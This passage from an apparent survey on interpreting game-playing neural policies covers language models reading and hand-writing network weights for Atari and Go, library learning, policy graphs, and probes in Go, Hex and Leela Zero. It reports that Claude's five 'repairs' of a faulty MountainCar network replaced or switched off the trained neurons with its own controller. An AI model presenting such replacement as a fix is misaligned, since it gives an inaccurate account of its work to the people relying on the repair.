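| Pong | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Freeway | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Breakout | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |

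Claude was right in 14 of the 20 main attempts. It also recognised two untrained networks as untrained, which shows that it does not name a game for every set of numbers it receives. Its stated confidence averaged 0.71 when it was right and 0.23 when it was wrong.

For Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road from the bottom of the screen to the top, the clue was in the output layer. Every action that pushes the joystick up had a positive bias, a constant that raises the action's score in every state. For Pong and Breakout, Claude picked out the bytes with unusually large weights and matched them to memory addresses it remembered. In Breakout, for example, it identified byte 99 as the ball's horizontal position and byte 101 as its vertical position. Both labels agree with a published map of Atari memory.

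Kundu distinguishes reading, which is finding the bytes a network relies on, from recall, which is naming what those bytes hold. For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude found the bytes that stood out, including 42, 47 and 116, but did not recall a memory map that fitted them. In seven attempts to identify the game, it answered Breakout three times, Montezuma's Revenge twice, and Frostbite and Asterix once each. A decision tree for Atari also depends on outside knowledge when its tests use names such as "ball_y".

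Kundu checked Claude's choice of bytes by calculating the size of each row of weights, much as Goedecke had done. Claude's choices matched the largest rows almost exactly, but this doesn't establish how much each byte affects play. A byte that hardly changes during a game may have little effect despite its large weights. In a separate test with a MountainCar network, one input had weights of up to 17, while those of all the others stayed below 0.8. Claude correctly took this as a sign that the input was the car's velocity, which never exceeds 0.07. The choice of units makes the coefficients of a linear policy misleading, but here it was a useful clue.

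The test with reordered neurons turned out to be weak. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the network's decisions, so a reader that traces calculations from layer to layer should give the same answer. But a reader that looks at only one row at a time should too, because each row still contains the same 64 numbers in a different order. As a stronger control, Kundu suggests rearranging the input bytes, which would make remembered addresses useless unless the reader worked out the new arrangement.

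### Answers that came from the shape of the network

Another experiment used networks for four standard control problems: cart-pole, Acrobot, MountainCar and LunarLander. These problems have different numbers of inputs and actions, so Kundu added dummy ones until every network had eight inputs and four outputs. Unfortunately, LunarLander networks already have this shape without dummies, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts.

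Kundu tried again with ten inputs and five outputs, which happened to be the shape of a task from another collection. Claude wrongly named that task in 21 of 28 attempts. It answered correctly in the other seven, which were the only attempts in which it mentioned unused inputs or padding.

The cart-pole networks show that Claude can hold to a wrong first guess despite contrary evidence. Cart-pole has only two actions, so the networks' two extra outputs duplicated the real ones, and the weights gave outputs 0 and 2 nearly identical scores. In the first version of the experiment, Claude noticed this every time but explained it as LunarLander's pair of side engines. Its confidence in wrong answers was about 0.82, no lower than in right ones.

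Kundu found the same pattern outside games. When asked what data or task had produced a network, Claude fell back on common answers. It answered "English" for every text model, including one trained on Python code, and often answered "handwritten digits" for networks that draw simple shapes. It did better when asked about structure that it could calculate from the weights, such as which parts of a text model copy earlier text. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a model that reads weights without tools, and describes the model as combining local arithmetic with prior expectations rather than tracing how values flow through the network.

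### Breakout players written one number at a time

To write a network, a language model has to choose a strategy and express it in weights. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the rules and source code of three miniature Atari games, and it wrote each network in a single reply without testing it. Kundu lists the scores they reported:

| Game | Astra's network | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
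|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

The large lead in Breakout is probably partly due to a weak baseline. Goworek and colleagues cite a carefully tuned PPO agent that scored 679 in the miniature Breakout, though the set-ups may differ. Their three attempts with Astra scored 514, 550 and 307. They also asked Astra for networks to play on mirrored and upside-down boards, which exist nowhere else, and these networks averaged 515. The network for the normal board scored almost nothing on either, so Astra was not simply reproducing a network it had seen.

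Kundu's version used the real Atari Breakout and its 128 memory bytes. The prompt gave the game's rules but not the meaning of any byte, and Claude had to write every weight in one reply. Claude's five networks scored 51.2, 40.9, 27.1, 25.5 and 24.5, while PPO reached 27.5 after 10 million steps. The best network scored almost twice as much as PPO, and the median network scored about the same as PPO.

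All five networks moved the paddle towards the ball. In simplified form, with one neuron and no second layer, such a network could look like this:

```
h = tanh(100 * (ball_x - paddle_x))

score for right:     h
score for left:     -h
score for no move:   0.8
```

The function tanh maps any number to the range −1 to 1. If the ball is 10 units to the right of the paddle, the difference after division by 255 is about 0.039, h is close to 1, and the paddle moves right. At 2 units, h is about 0.66 and the paddle stays still. Together, the constants 100 and 0.8 make the paddle move only if the ball is more than 2.8 units away, although neither constant looks like that threshold.

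Claude took the ball's position from byte 99 and the paddle's from byte 72, and said it remembered both from published lists. The bytes were correct, but the pixel offsets it remembered were off by two or three. This did little harm because the paddle does not respond to small differences. The result depends on knowing this game's memory and would not carry over to a game whose memory nobody has mapped.

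Claude could do without the map when it had feedback. In another test, it could run up to 25 batches of 32 games and see the values of the bytes it requested. From these records, it worked out that bytes 103 and 105 give the ball's direction and that byte 70 tracks the paddle better than byte 72, which lags. The two resulting networks scored 184.7 and 92.1. Bytes 70, 103 and 105 are also among the six with the largest weights in the Breakout network that PPO trained. So the weights can help identify useful bytes before anyone knows what they hold, and recordings of play can then help determine what they hold.

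A run limited to five batches scored 0. Claude found a sign error in the last batch and corrected it without testing again, but the corrected network never pressed the button that serves the ball.

### Repairs that replace the policy

Finding the fault in a trained policy and changing only the weights responsible would be good evidence that a language model understood the policy. Kundu gave Claude a MountainCar network that always pushed right and never reached the flag. Claude correctly explained that the output layer favoured pushing right in every state and that the car's engine was too weak to climb the hill directly. Each of Claude's five edits raised the success rate from 0 to at least 99.9 per cent.

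But all five edits replaced the network's learned behavior instead of correcting it. Each edit turned one neuron into tanh(1000v), where v is the car's velocity, so that its value is close to −1 when the car is moving left and close to 1 when it is moving right. It then connected this neuron to the outputs so that the car pushes in its direction of motion. Four of the edits switched off the trained neurons, and the fifth overrode them. Claude also replaced the policy of a LunarLander network that hovered without landing, using a standard hand-written controller it knew from memory.

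### Atari as an exact threshold in a Go network

The most elaborate network in Kundu's study plays Go on a 9-by-9 board. Its 243 inputs record whether each of the 81 points holds one of the player's stones, holds an opponent's stone or is empty. Six layers of 512 neurons follow, and the 82 outputs score every point and the option to pass. The network has 1,480,274 weights, all initially zero. Claude wrote Python code to fill them in, but it could not run the network, simulate a game or fit the weights to data.

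The neurons use the ReLU function, and the design works like a program that runs one step per layer:

1. The first five layers copy the positions of both players' stones forward unchanged, so that later layers can still refer to the board.
2. Beside this copy, each layer carries a running score for each of the 81 possible moves. ReLU would erase a negative score, so Claude added a constant such as 100 to all of them. A score of −3 then travels as 97, and the order of the moves stays the same.
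3. Other neurons check for facts about the position and add to or subtract from the running scores. The first checks concern captures, escapes from capture, moves that put one's own stones in atari, and moves that fill one's own eyes (the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive). Later ones concern contact between stones, connections and distance from the edge.
4. The last layer outputs the final scores, and the player chooses the highest-scoring legal move.

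The board copy and the scores take up 243 of the 512 neurons in a layer and leave 269 for the checks. A check for a capture can be exact. Suppose an enemy stone at P has the neighbours M, A, B and C. A move at M captures the stone if M is its only liberty, and a single neuron can test for this:

```
capture at M = max(0, enemy_P + empty_M
                      + own_A + own_B + own_C - 4)
```

Each of the five terms is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The result is 1 if all five hold and 0 otherwise. This simplified example is not taken from Claude's network, but Kundu describes neurons there that also output exactly 1 when a neighbouring enemy chain has one liberty. The 4 is a threshold, like 83.5 in a Pong tree, but its meaning is obvious because it makes the neuron respond only when every condition is met.

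Atari is harder to recognise in longer chains. The network that Claude wrote without any feedback recognises it from a list of shapes with one to three stones. In runs that allowed 25 or 50 batches of test games, Claude used a more general method in which each layer passes information about liberties from one stone to the next along a chain. Kundu reports that the original study's Go network did this too. A network with six layers can take only a few such steps, whereas a short recursive function can follow a ladder of any length. In one run, Claude dropped a bonus for escaping from atari because the escaping stones often ran into ladders.

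The network written without feedback won 93.8 and 87.5 per cent of its games against two small PPO networks, and 85.2 per cent against a PPO network of its own size. These opponents were weak. A simple program that captures when it can and otherwise plays almost at random won 42 per cent of its games against the largest. That opponent had trained on 0.71 million games, compared with 20 million for its counterpart in the original study. Access to test games did not consistently raise the average win rate, which was 88.8, 89.5, 95.7 and 90.2 per cent with 0, 10, 25 and 50 batches.

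The result shows that concepts such as atari, capture and connection can be expressed as arithmetic in an ordinary network, without training. But Claude already had these concepts, as Coulom did when choosing features for a Go program in 2007. Although only 1.1 to 2.0 per cent of the weights are non-zero, that is still 16,000 to 30,000 numbers, and a person would much rather read the Python code that generated them.

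### Turning weights back into code

Language models can easily translate networks of this kind back into programs. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's miniature Breakout network to Claude Opus 5.5 and to a separate run of Astra, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. Both could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network or the game. Their programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 states tested.

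The translations agree on how the network plays. Two neurons detect the ball's direction. Four others calculate where it will come down, allowing for rebounds from the walls, and the next layer sends the paddle to that column. The network ignores the bricks. Translations of three networks written by other language models also matched perfectly, including one network that scored only 1 point, so the method reproduces bad strategies as well as good ones.

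This is the kind of result that program extraction aims for, a short explanation with complete fidelity on the tested states. But language models had written all four networks, and such networks look very different from trained ones:

| Miniature Breakout network | Non-zero weights | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
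| Trained with PPO | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

In Astra's network, large weights make the neurons that choose the move switch fully on or off, so each corresponds to a yes-or-no test. A trained network spreads its calculation over thousands of small weights, and a given neuron may not represent an idea that has a name. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) proposes that a language model first works out a symbolic solution and then expresses it in weights. In its experiments with unpublished games, a single standard PPO update destroyed most of a written network's success.

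Translating the network back into code may therefore work so well because the network began as code. Goworek and colleagues also tried recognising handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a simple program. Astra's networks averaged 50 per cent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82 per cent, and a trained network of the same size reached 97 per cent. Much of what a strong Go network has learned may be closer to digit recognition than to the rule for atari. Researchers usually look for concepts in such networks with other tools, such as probes.

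When a simple program exists for a game, having a language model write weights adds an unnecessary step for anyone who wants to read the program. Every language model that Goworek and colleagues tested scored higher with Python code than with weights. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 and a network that scored about 31.

For trained policies, the reading tests required much less than a program. "Pong" is the correct answer whether the network follows the ball or the opponent's paddle. With memory bytes as inputs, one could go further and compare the weights on the ball's height with those on the opponent's. Large weights on the opponent's byte would be a good reason to test the network in a changed game such as LazyEnemy.

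## Grouping low-level rules into reusable functions

People supplied the concepts in most readable programs for Atari and Go. But the 384 numeric tests in VIPER's decision tree for Pong may repeat a few ideas with different numbers, and software could try to find those ideas after the tree is built.

When programmers see the same few lines in several places, they move the lines into a function, name it and call it wherever they need it. Library learning automates this step by finding fragments that recur in a collection of programs and replacing them with calls to new functions, which together make up the library.

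### Fewer symbols as the goal

Software needs some way to decide which functions are worth having. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, used length, and the main successors of their system do the same. They look for the library that minimises

total = size of the library + size of all programs rewritten with it

The library's size has to count towards the total. Otherwise, one could turn every program into a library function and shrink each program to a single call.

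Suppose an extracted Pong program contains the following rule in eight places, each time with a different number where this copy has −4:

```
if ball_dx > 0 and ball_y - pad_y <= -4:  up
else:                                     stay
```

The paddle moves up if the ball is approaching and is at least four pixels higher. Counting every name, number and operator, the rule has 12 symbols, so eight copies cost 96. A function can hold the shared part and take the number as a parameter:

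```
chase(k) = if ball_dx > 0 and ball_y - pad_y <= k:  up
           else:                                    stay
```

The function takes 13 symbols, 12 for its body and one for its name. Each of the eight copies becomes a call such as `chase(-4)`, which takes two symbols, so the new total is 13 + 8 × 2 = 29. Even with only two copies, the function would reduce the total from 24 symbols to 17.

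The short version makes exactly the same decisions as the long one and keeps all eight numbers, including any that are accidents of the training sample. But library learning makes the numbers easier to test, because they become values of a single parameter. One can set all eight to the same value and replay the game. If the score doesn't drop, the parameter is unnecessary and the total falls to 21.

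Shortening a program does not necessarily make it more meaningful. Each test in VIPER's Pong tree has the form "if variable is at most number", which takes four symbols. The whole tree, including its 385 leaves, has 1,921 symbols. A function that stands for "if … is at most …" would save one symbol per test and shrink the tree by 20 per cent, to 1,544 symbols, but a reader would learn nothing about Pong from it.

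### Merging two fragments

In each cycle, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve a set of small tasks, turns code that its solutions share into new functions in its programming language, and trains a neural network to guide the next search. In one experiment, it learned after six cycles to sort a list of numbers with five calls to functions from its library, including one that finds the nth largest number. In the original language, the same program needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

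DreamCoder finds shared pieces by rewriting each program in many equivalent ways. One small example has about 10¹⁴ rewritings. A compact data structure avoids listing them one by one, but the method is still too slow and needs too much memory for large collections of long programs. Two systems published in late 2022, babble and Stitch, look for functions more directly.

*babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) merges fragments using anti-unification, a technique from around 1970. The software compares two fragments from the outermost operation inwards, copying the symbols they share into a new function and inserting a parameter wherever they differ. It records the two values each parameter replaces and reuses the parameter if the same pair comes up again. Two copies of the paddle rule, one with −4 and the other with −6, differ in only one of their 12 symbols, the last number, so merging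 them gives `chase(k)`.

The reuse of parameters can uncover a relationship between numbers. In simplified form, one of the examples in *babble* merges a program that draws a hexagon with one that draws an octagon:

```
rotate_copies(side(6), 6, 2*pi/6)
rotate_copies(side(8), 8, 2*pi/8)

merged:  rotate_copies(side(X), X, 2*pi/X)
```

The pair 6 and 8 occurs three times, so a single parameter sets the shape of a side, the number of sides and the angle between them. This works only because the programs write out the division that gives the angle. If they contained the results, 1.0472 and 0.7854, the software would need a second parameter and would lose the connection between the angle and the number of sides. The thresholds in an extracted tree are all finished results like these.

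*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stitch, which starts with an empty function and fills it in one symbol at a time. Stitch keeps a list of the places in the code that the unfinished function matches. Adding a symbol never adds places to this list, so Stitch can calculate the most code that any completed version could save and drop unpromising functions early. It ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method and used about a hundredth of the memory. Stitch took between a few seconds and a few minutes on collections of a few hundred drawing programs, with average lengths of 76 to 189 symbols. VIPER's Pong tree is smaller than such a collection, so its size is unlikely to be the main obstacle, although one deeply nested tree may behave differently from hundreds of short programs.

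Stitch compares code symbol by symbol, so it doesn't recognize that x + 1 and 1 + x mean the same thing, an example given in *AbstractBeam* (2024). babble can recognize such matches because it also accepts a list of equations, such as x + y = y + x, and searches all the rewritings they allow. Cao and colleagues reduced three drawing programs from 196 symbols in total to 81 by matching on appearance alone, and to 72 when they also gave babble the equation that scaling a figure by 1 leaves it unchanged.

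### What happens to the staircase

The staircase tree approximates the rule "move up if the ball is above the paddle" with axis-parallel tests. Its first 15 steps have the same form and differ only in their cut-offs for the paddle and the ball: 10 and 5, then 20 and 15, then 30 and 25, and so on. The ball's cut-off is always five less than the paddle's. But when the software merges the first two steps, it replaces the paddle cut-offs, 10 and 20, with a parameter X and the ball cut-offs, 5 and 15, with a separate parameter Y. The resulting function, `step(X, Y)`, has two free parameters and does not include the relationship between the ball and the paddle.

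| Version of the program | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Original staircase | 156 |
| With `step(X, Y)` | 63 |
| With `step(X)`, which sets the ball's cut-off to X − 5 | 50 |
| "If ball_y ≤ paddle_y, move up, otherwise move down" | 6 |

To find `step(X)`, babble would need an equation that lets it rewrite 5 as 10 − 5 and 15 as 20 − 5. Someone would have to supply the offset of 5, or the software would have to try many offsets, each of which adds more rewritings to search. A loop could then replace the 15 calls. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) mentions Szalinski, a tool that uses such equations to recover repeated structure from 3D models that list every part separately. However, CART builds staircases with irregular steps. If the offset is 5 in one step and 7 in the next, no exact equation covers both.

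Methods that preserve every decision can't turn the staircase into the six-symbol rule in the last row of the table, because the two disagree in some states. The six-symbol rule is shorter and better, but reaching it requires an approximation. The game then has to be replayed to check whether the approximation made play worse.

Some methods do allow approximations. *ShapeMOD* (2021) looks for recurring operations in programs that build 3D shapes, where the numbers vary continuously. Its simple baseline method replaces a continuous parameter with a constant if at least 90 per cent of the parameter's values lie within 0.05 of their average. A tolerance of a few pixels, applied to the gap between the two cut-offs, could reveal a roughly constant offset even in an irregular staircase. But the software would first have to compute that gap, which appears nowhere in the code. Giving the tree-building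 algorithm the difference between the ball and paddle positions from the start, as INTERPRETER does, is simpler.

### Library learning in a maze and in miniature Atari games

*Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi, 2023) applied library learning to trained policies. The agents were trained on a maze, where the agent sees a 5-by-5 area, and on miniature versions of Asterix and Space Invaders with a 10-by-10 grid. The programs could look up a cell, compare its contents with an object such as a wall or an enemy, combine conditions and choose an action.

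Finding a program for a whole game was too hard, so the researchers cut the recordings into short stretches and looked for programs that reproduced every action in a stretch. They started with stretches of three actions and moved on to longer ones whenever the programs could reproduce at least 10 per cent of the stretches at the current length. After each round, they used DreamCoder's method to extract shared functions from the successful programs. They compared DreamCoder's guided search with CodeT5, a language model for code, as ways of writing the programs.

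| Environment | Functions found with DreamCoder's search | Functions found with CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 17 | 27 |
| Asterix | 4 | 8 |
| Space Invaders | 15 | 23 |

The larger libraries were not better. CodeT5 tended to produce functions that did similar things with different code. In both Atari games, it imitated the agents less accurately with a library than without one, and in Space Invaders it used library functions even where the basic instructions would have been simpler.

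Some of the functions are easy to understand. One from the maze, labelled only `f1`, turns the agent left if a particular cell in its view contains a given object, and otherwise moves it forward. Someone who checked where the cell lies could give the function a sensible name. Other functions are hard to follow even when the program that uses them is short. One program reproduces 24 steps in the maze with a single call to `f5`, passing it the coordinates 0 and 3 and an object that depends on which way the agent faces. A reader has to work through five more functions nested inside `f5` to find out what the call does.

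These libraries also don't describe a complete policy. The programs reproduced stretches of up to about 50 actions, while full games lasted up to 1,000. A program can fit a short stretch for the wrong reasons, and Eberhardinger and colleagues warn that the resulting explanations may be incorrect.

*Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming* (Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on the maze, replaces DreamCoder's method with Stitch and evolves the programs through random changes and recombination. It reports similar performance with much less computation. It allows only functions below a size limit of 10, because larger ones can be too specific to reuse, and leaves a program for the entire policy to future work.

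Nobody appears to have applied library learning to a complete decision tree for an Atari game, or to rules extracted from a strong Go network. Work from 2026 has addressed other problems. For example, the agent in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) adds functions to a library as it moves between environments, but it writes them for its own use rather than extracting them from a trained policy.

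If someone built a library from an Atari tree, editing it would be a good test of whether its functions are concepts. Kohler and colleagues stopped their short Pong program from following the opponent by changing one variable in one test. In a tree with hundreds of tests, the opponent's paddle may appear in dozens of places. If a library function groups these tests, one edit to it should correct them all, and the agent should then play well in LazyEnemy. If the edit helps in some places and causes mistakes in others, the function has grouped rules that look alike but serve different purposes.

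### Fragments that help with a new task

A fragment may also be worth keeping if it is useful in a task it did not come from. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (Alikhasi and Lelis, 2024) looked for such fragments inside trained networks. It used the exact conversion of a ReLU network into a tree, in which every subtree is itself a policy. A single hidden layer of d neurons gives 3ᵈ different policies. Ten neurons give 59,049 and 64 give about 3 × 10³⁰, so the researchers kept their networks small enough to examine every policy.

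They turned each of these policies into an "option", a single choice that makes the agent follow the policy for a fixed number of steps. To select useful options, they calculated how long an agent that chooses at random would take to reproduce a successful sequence from another task:

loss = length of the sequence / probability of choosing it at random

With four possible actions and a sequence of four steps, the probability is 1/256 and the loss is 1,024 steps. If the agent also has an option that performs the whole sequence, it only has to make one choice out of five, so the loss falls to 4 × 5 = 20. A useless option would raise it to 4 × 5⁴ = 2,500. As in library learning, a new option is worth adding only if it reduces the loss by more than the extra choice increases it.

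In two grid worlds, agents with the selected options learned new tasks faster than agents whose options came from whole policies. This is better evidence than a reduction in the number of symbols, because it shows that the fragments are useful in other tasks. But the selected options still aren't readable, because they have no names and their tests are weighted sums of the inputs.

### Grouping situations instead of code

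Another approach groups states in which the agent behaves similarly, regardless of how the code looks. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) build an abstract policy graph, in which each node is a group of states and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another.

Their algorithm first sorts recorded states by the action the agent takes. It then splits each group according to yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent has a certain item, if the feature makes a large difference to the future reward the agent can expect. Ignoring the sign, the measure is

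importance = |average value with − average value without| × √(share with × share without)

Suppose half the states in a group have the item, and the average values are −2 with it and −6 without it. The item's importance is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. In the experiments, the algorithm kept splitting until no feature in any group had an importance above 1. Finally, it counts how often the agent's action leads from each group to each of the others.

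Topin and Veloso tested this on an invented manufacturing task, in which the agent has to make items that require other items as ingredients. One group in a sample graph contains all the states in which the agent has items 2 and 3, and in these states it always makes item 1, the final product. The group is easy to interpret because items 2 and 3 are exactly the ingredients of item 1.

They also tested the groups on states the algorithm had not seen. In tasks with 15 items and 32,768 states, the groups identified which features mattered in a state with over 93 per cent accuracy after the algorithm had seen 10 per cent of the states, and with 98.7 per cent after 80 per cent. The graph also forecast the agent's later actions correctly when actions had predictable results. When results depended partly on chance, forecasts further into the future were gradually less accurate. The graphs also stayed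 compact, as the number of groups increased more slowly than the number of items when the tasks grew from 32 states to more than a billion.

Prediction on new states is the natural test for such groups. In Pong, an algorithm could start from the 385 leaves of VIPER's tree and merge those that have the same action and usually lead to the same next leaves. The merged groups should predict the agent's next few actions in new games nearly as well as the separate leaves do, and much better than random groups of the same size.

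The manufacturing task is a favourable case, however, because its yes-or-no features match its rules. In Pong, someone would first have to turn positions into such features. A feature such as "ball_y is at most 83.5" would bring back the old thresholds, while "the ball is above the paddle" would supply the concept that the method was supposed to find. The algorithm could also group states that have similar values but little else in common. For example, an agent may expect the same future reward when it moves up to meet the ball as when it moves up to return to the middle.

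Later graphs relax some of these requirements. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes graphs that record how often the agent takes each action in each simplified situation, without assuming anything about how the agent works inside. Such a graph can also play the game by choosing actions from the recorded probabilities, so researchers can measure its reward and fidelity as they would for a decision tree.

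Other methods group states by the network's internal activity. *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2024) does this for Ninja, a platform game. In one cluster, the agent prepares to jump to a lower ledge before a higher one comes into view. That is a believable concept, but a person found it by looking at pictures from the cluster. Topin and Veloso note that a 2016 study of DQN networks by Zahavy and colleagues also needed a human to draw the groups and work out what their members shared. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses a method that converts a network with memory into a diagram of a few states and transitions. The diagram can show that the behaviour repeats in a cycle, but it is hard even for a person to tell what the individual states mean.

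### Names from a language model

A language model can suggest what a group means. *LILO* (Grand, Wong et al., 2023) combined Stitch with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name and describe each new function from examples of its use. In string-editing tasks, Stitch turned the expression "a or e or i or o or u", which appeared in many programs, into a function called `fn_42`. The language model renamed it `vowel_regex` and could then use that name to describe later functions, such as one that replaces consonants.

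The names affected how well another language model, Codex, could write programs with the library. These are the average shares of test tasks it solved:

| What Codex received | String editing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| No library | 76.1% | 32.1% |
| Library with unnamed functions | 53.2% | 21.0% |
| Library with named functions | 62.9% | 21.0% |

Unnamed functions made the programs shorter but harder for the language model to use. Naming the functions recovered part of the lost performance in string editing but none in drawing. Grand and colleagues attribute the drawing result to mistakes in the descriptions. The language model described one function as doubling a length that stayed constant, and it named two polygon functions after the loop they contained instead of the shape they drew. Because it named the functions one after another, it also repeated earlier statements where they no longer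 applied. The complete LILO system did better, at 77.1 per cent in string editing and 48.9 per cent in drawing, but it also included a conventional program search.

Current language models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. In Pong, the greater risk is that a model gives a group of rules a name that fits the game but not the code, such as "track the ball" when only some of the rules do that.

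A name is easier to check if it comes with code. The agent in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* writes each concept as a Python function that examines the state of the game and returns true or false. A language model could do the same for a group of Pong rules:

```
def ball_above_paddle(state):
    return state.ball_y <= state.paddle_y
```

One can run this function on thousands of recorded states and count how often it returns true where the group's rules move the paddle up and false where they move it down. The group should also cover a fair number of states, since a description that fits only three is too narrow to be a useful concept, even if it is always right about them. Krishnan and colleagues measure this for their chess rules as coverage, the share of positions in which a rule applies.

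Another check is to change the concept and see whether the decision changes. *ConceptTree* (2026) does this for a robot controller whose decision tree tests concepts directly, so one can alter a single concept, rerun the tree and compare the two actions. The concepts are fixed before the tree is built, and the comparison shows only how the tree responds. To test a network, one has to change the game itself, as LazyEnemy does.

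A graph of well-chosen groups may not be the clearest way to present a policy to people. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared two summaries of how a team of agents behaves, one of which showed abstract policy graphs side by side. Participants answered questions about the agents' coordination better with the other summary. Topin and Veloso were running a user study of their graphs when they published, but their paper reports no results from people.

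A study could give one group of participants the original rules of a decision tree extracted from an Atari agent, and another group the same rules grouped into named functions. Both groups would predict the agent's actions in unfamiliar states and then try to correct a known fault, such as following the opponent's paddle. A third group should do the same tasks using functions with misleading names. If they did as well as the group with accurate names, any improvement over the original rules would come from the shorter code and not from the concepts the names describe.

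## Concepts found inside Go and chess networks

Researchers can look for concepts directly in the network instead of extracting a program and grouping its rules afterwards. When a network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that learns to predict from one layer's activations whether a concept, such as atari in Go, applies to the position. The probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so if it succeeds, the layer contains the information in a fairly accessible form.

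### Predicting what a Go teacher will mention

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* used about 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers commented move by move on weaker players' games. The researchers noted which of 30 common Go terms each comment contained, then trained probes to predict the terms from a network's activations. They probed one policy network trained to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and another, ELF OpenGo, trained by reinforcement learning, much like AlphaGo Zero.

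Each score below is the probability that a probe rates a position whose comment contains the term higher than one whose comment doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Term | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Cut | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | 0.58 | 0.58 |

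Atari scores poorly for such a basic idea, but the probe had to predict what reviewers would comment on, which is harder than predicting what is on the board. Reviewers often don't mention an atari that both players can see. When the researchers instead used written rules to check the board for cuts, eyes, ladders and walls, the probes averaged 0.96 and 0.98.

These board patterns were easiest to predict from the early layers, and the terms from the comments were easiest to predict from later ones. The later layers may therefore contain something closer to the ideas people use when discussing a game, including ones that are hard to define by a rule, such as sente (roughly, having the initiative).

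These probe results call for caution because the imitation network's input already groups stones by their number of liberties, so a probe could find atari there before the network has calculated anything. A probe can also succeed by detecting anything that tends to occur with its target. When the researchers tested ordinary words for comparison, "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, well above atari, probably because it tends to appear alongside certain Go concepts.

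### Recognising a concept and using it: Hex

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept it detects. The Go network that Claude wrote by hand, for example, copies the whole board from layer to layer. A probe could detect a wall of four stones at a given place in that copy, even if no later neuron checked for walls.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used both probes and behavioural tests to study an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex on a 9-by-9 board. The agent combines a network with tree search. The researchers chose nine patterns that people teach to new players, including the bridge, in which two stones share two empty neighbours.

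To exclude probes that succeed for trivial reasons, they trained a second set on scrambled boards. Every cell moved to a random new place, the same one each time, so the boards held the same information but the shapes no longer meant anything in Hex. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on real boards − accuracy on scrambled boards

If a probe is right 95 per cent of the time on real boards and 70 per cent on scrambled ones, its selectivity is 25 percentage points. Some patterns along the edge of the board had low selectivity because they can occur in so few ways that even the scrambled versions were easy to recognise.

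To test the agent's behaviour, the researchers built 100 boards per concept on which the agent wins only if it uses the concept. In the bridge test, the bridge is the last link in the agent's chain, and the opponent plays into one of the two shared cells. The agent must then play in the other cell or lose. By the end of training, the agent could use every concept of this kind to win.

The agent did less well with dead cells, which are empty cells that cannot affect the result whoever fills them. A player should never waste a move on one, but the agent did so in 25 per cent of the tests, so the rule "never fill a dead cell" does not accurately describe its play. The probes for these concepts were also weaker. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a wasted move if it wins anyway.

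The agent's behaviour began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. The tree search seems to have found the right moves first, and the network picked up the concepts as it learned to match the search.

A simpler explanation could also account for the test results. An agent that only knew to block a chain about to win could pass all the tests that require a winning move. Lovering and colleagues also didn't show that failing to recognise a concept on a particular board causes a mistake on that board. Showing this would require changing the activations and observing a change in the move.

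### One channel for ladder breakers in Leela Zero

Researchers have run such experiments on Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero. Its largest network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, and every channel holds one number for each point on the board. The network receives no information about ladders except the stones themselves.

A ladder fails if the defender has a stone, called a ladder breaker, in its path. The experimenters made 50 pairs of boards, each with one board that had a breaker and one that did not. The typical probability the network gave to continuing the attack was 39.7 per cent without a breaker and 3.4 per cent with one.

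They then ran the network on the boards without a breaker, but overwrote some of its activations with those from the matching boards that had one. This is called activation patching. If the overwritten numbers matter, the network should respond as if the breaker were there. With p as the probability of the ladder move, the measure is

effect = (log p after patching − log p without breaker) / (log p with breaker − log p without breaker)

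Overwriting channel 118 in the first five layers, 1,805 numbers in total, had an effect of 79.9 per cent, which corresponds to a fall in the probability from 39.7 to about 5.6 per cent. The next most influential channel had an effect of only 15.7 per cent.

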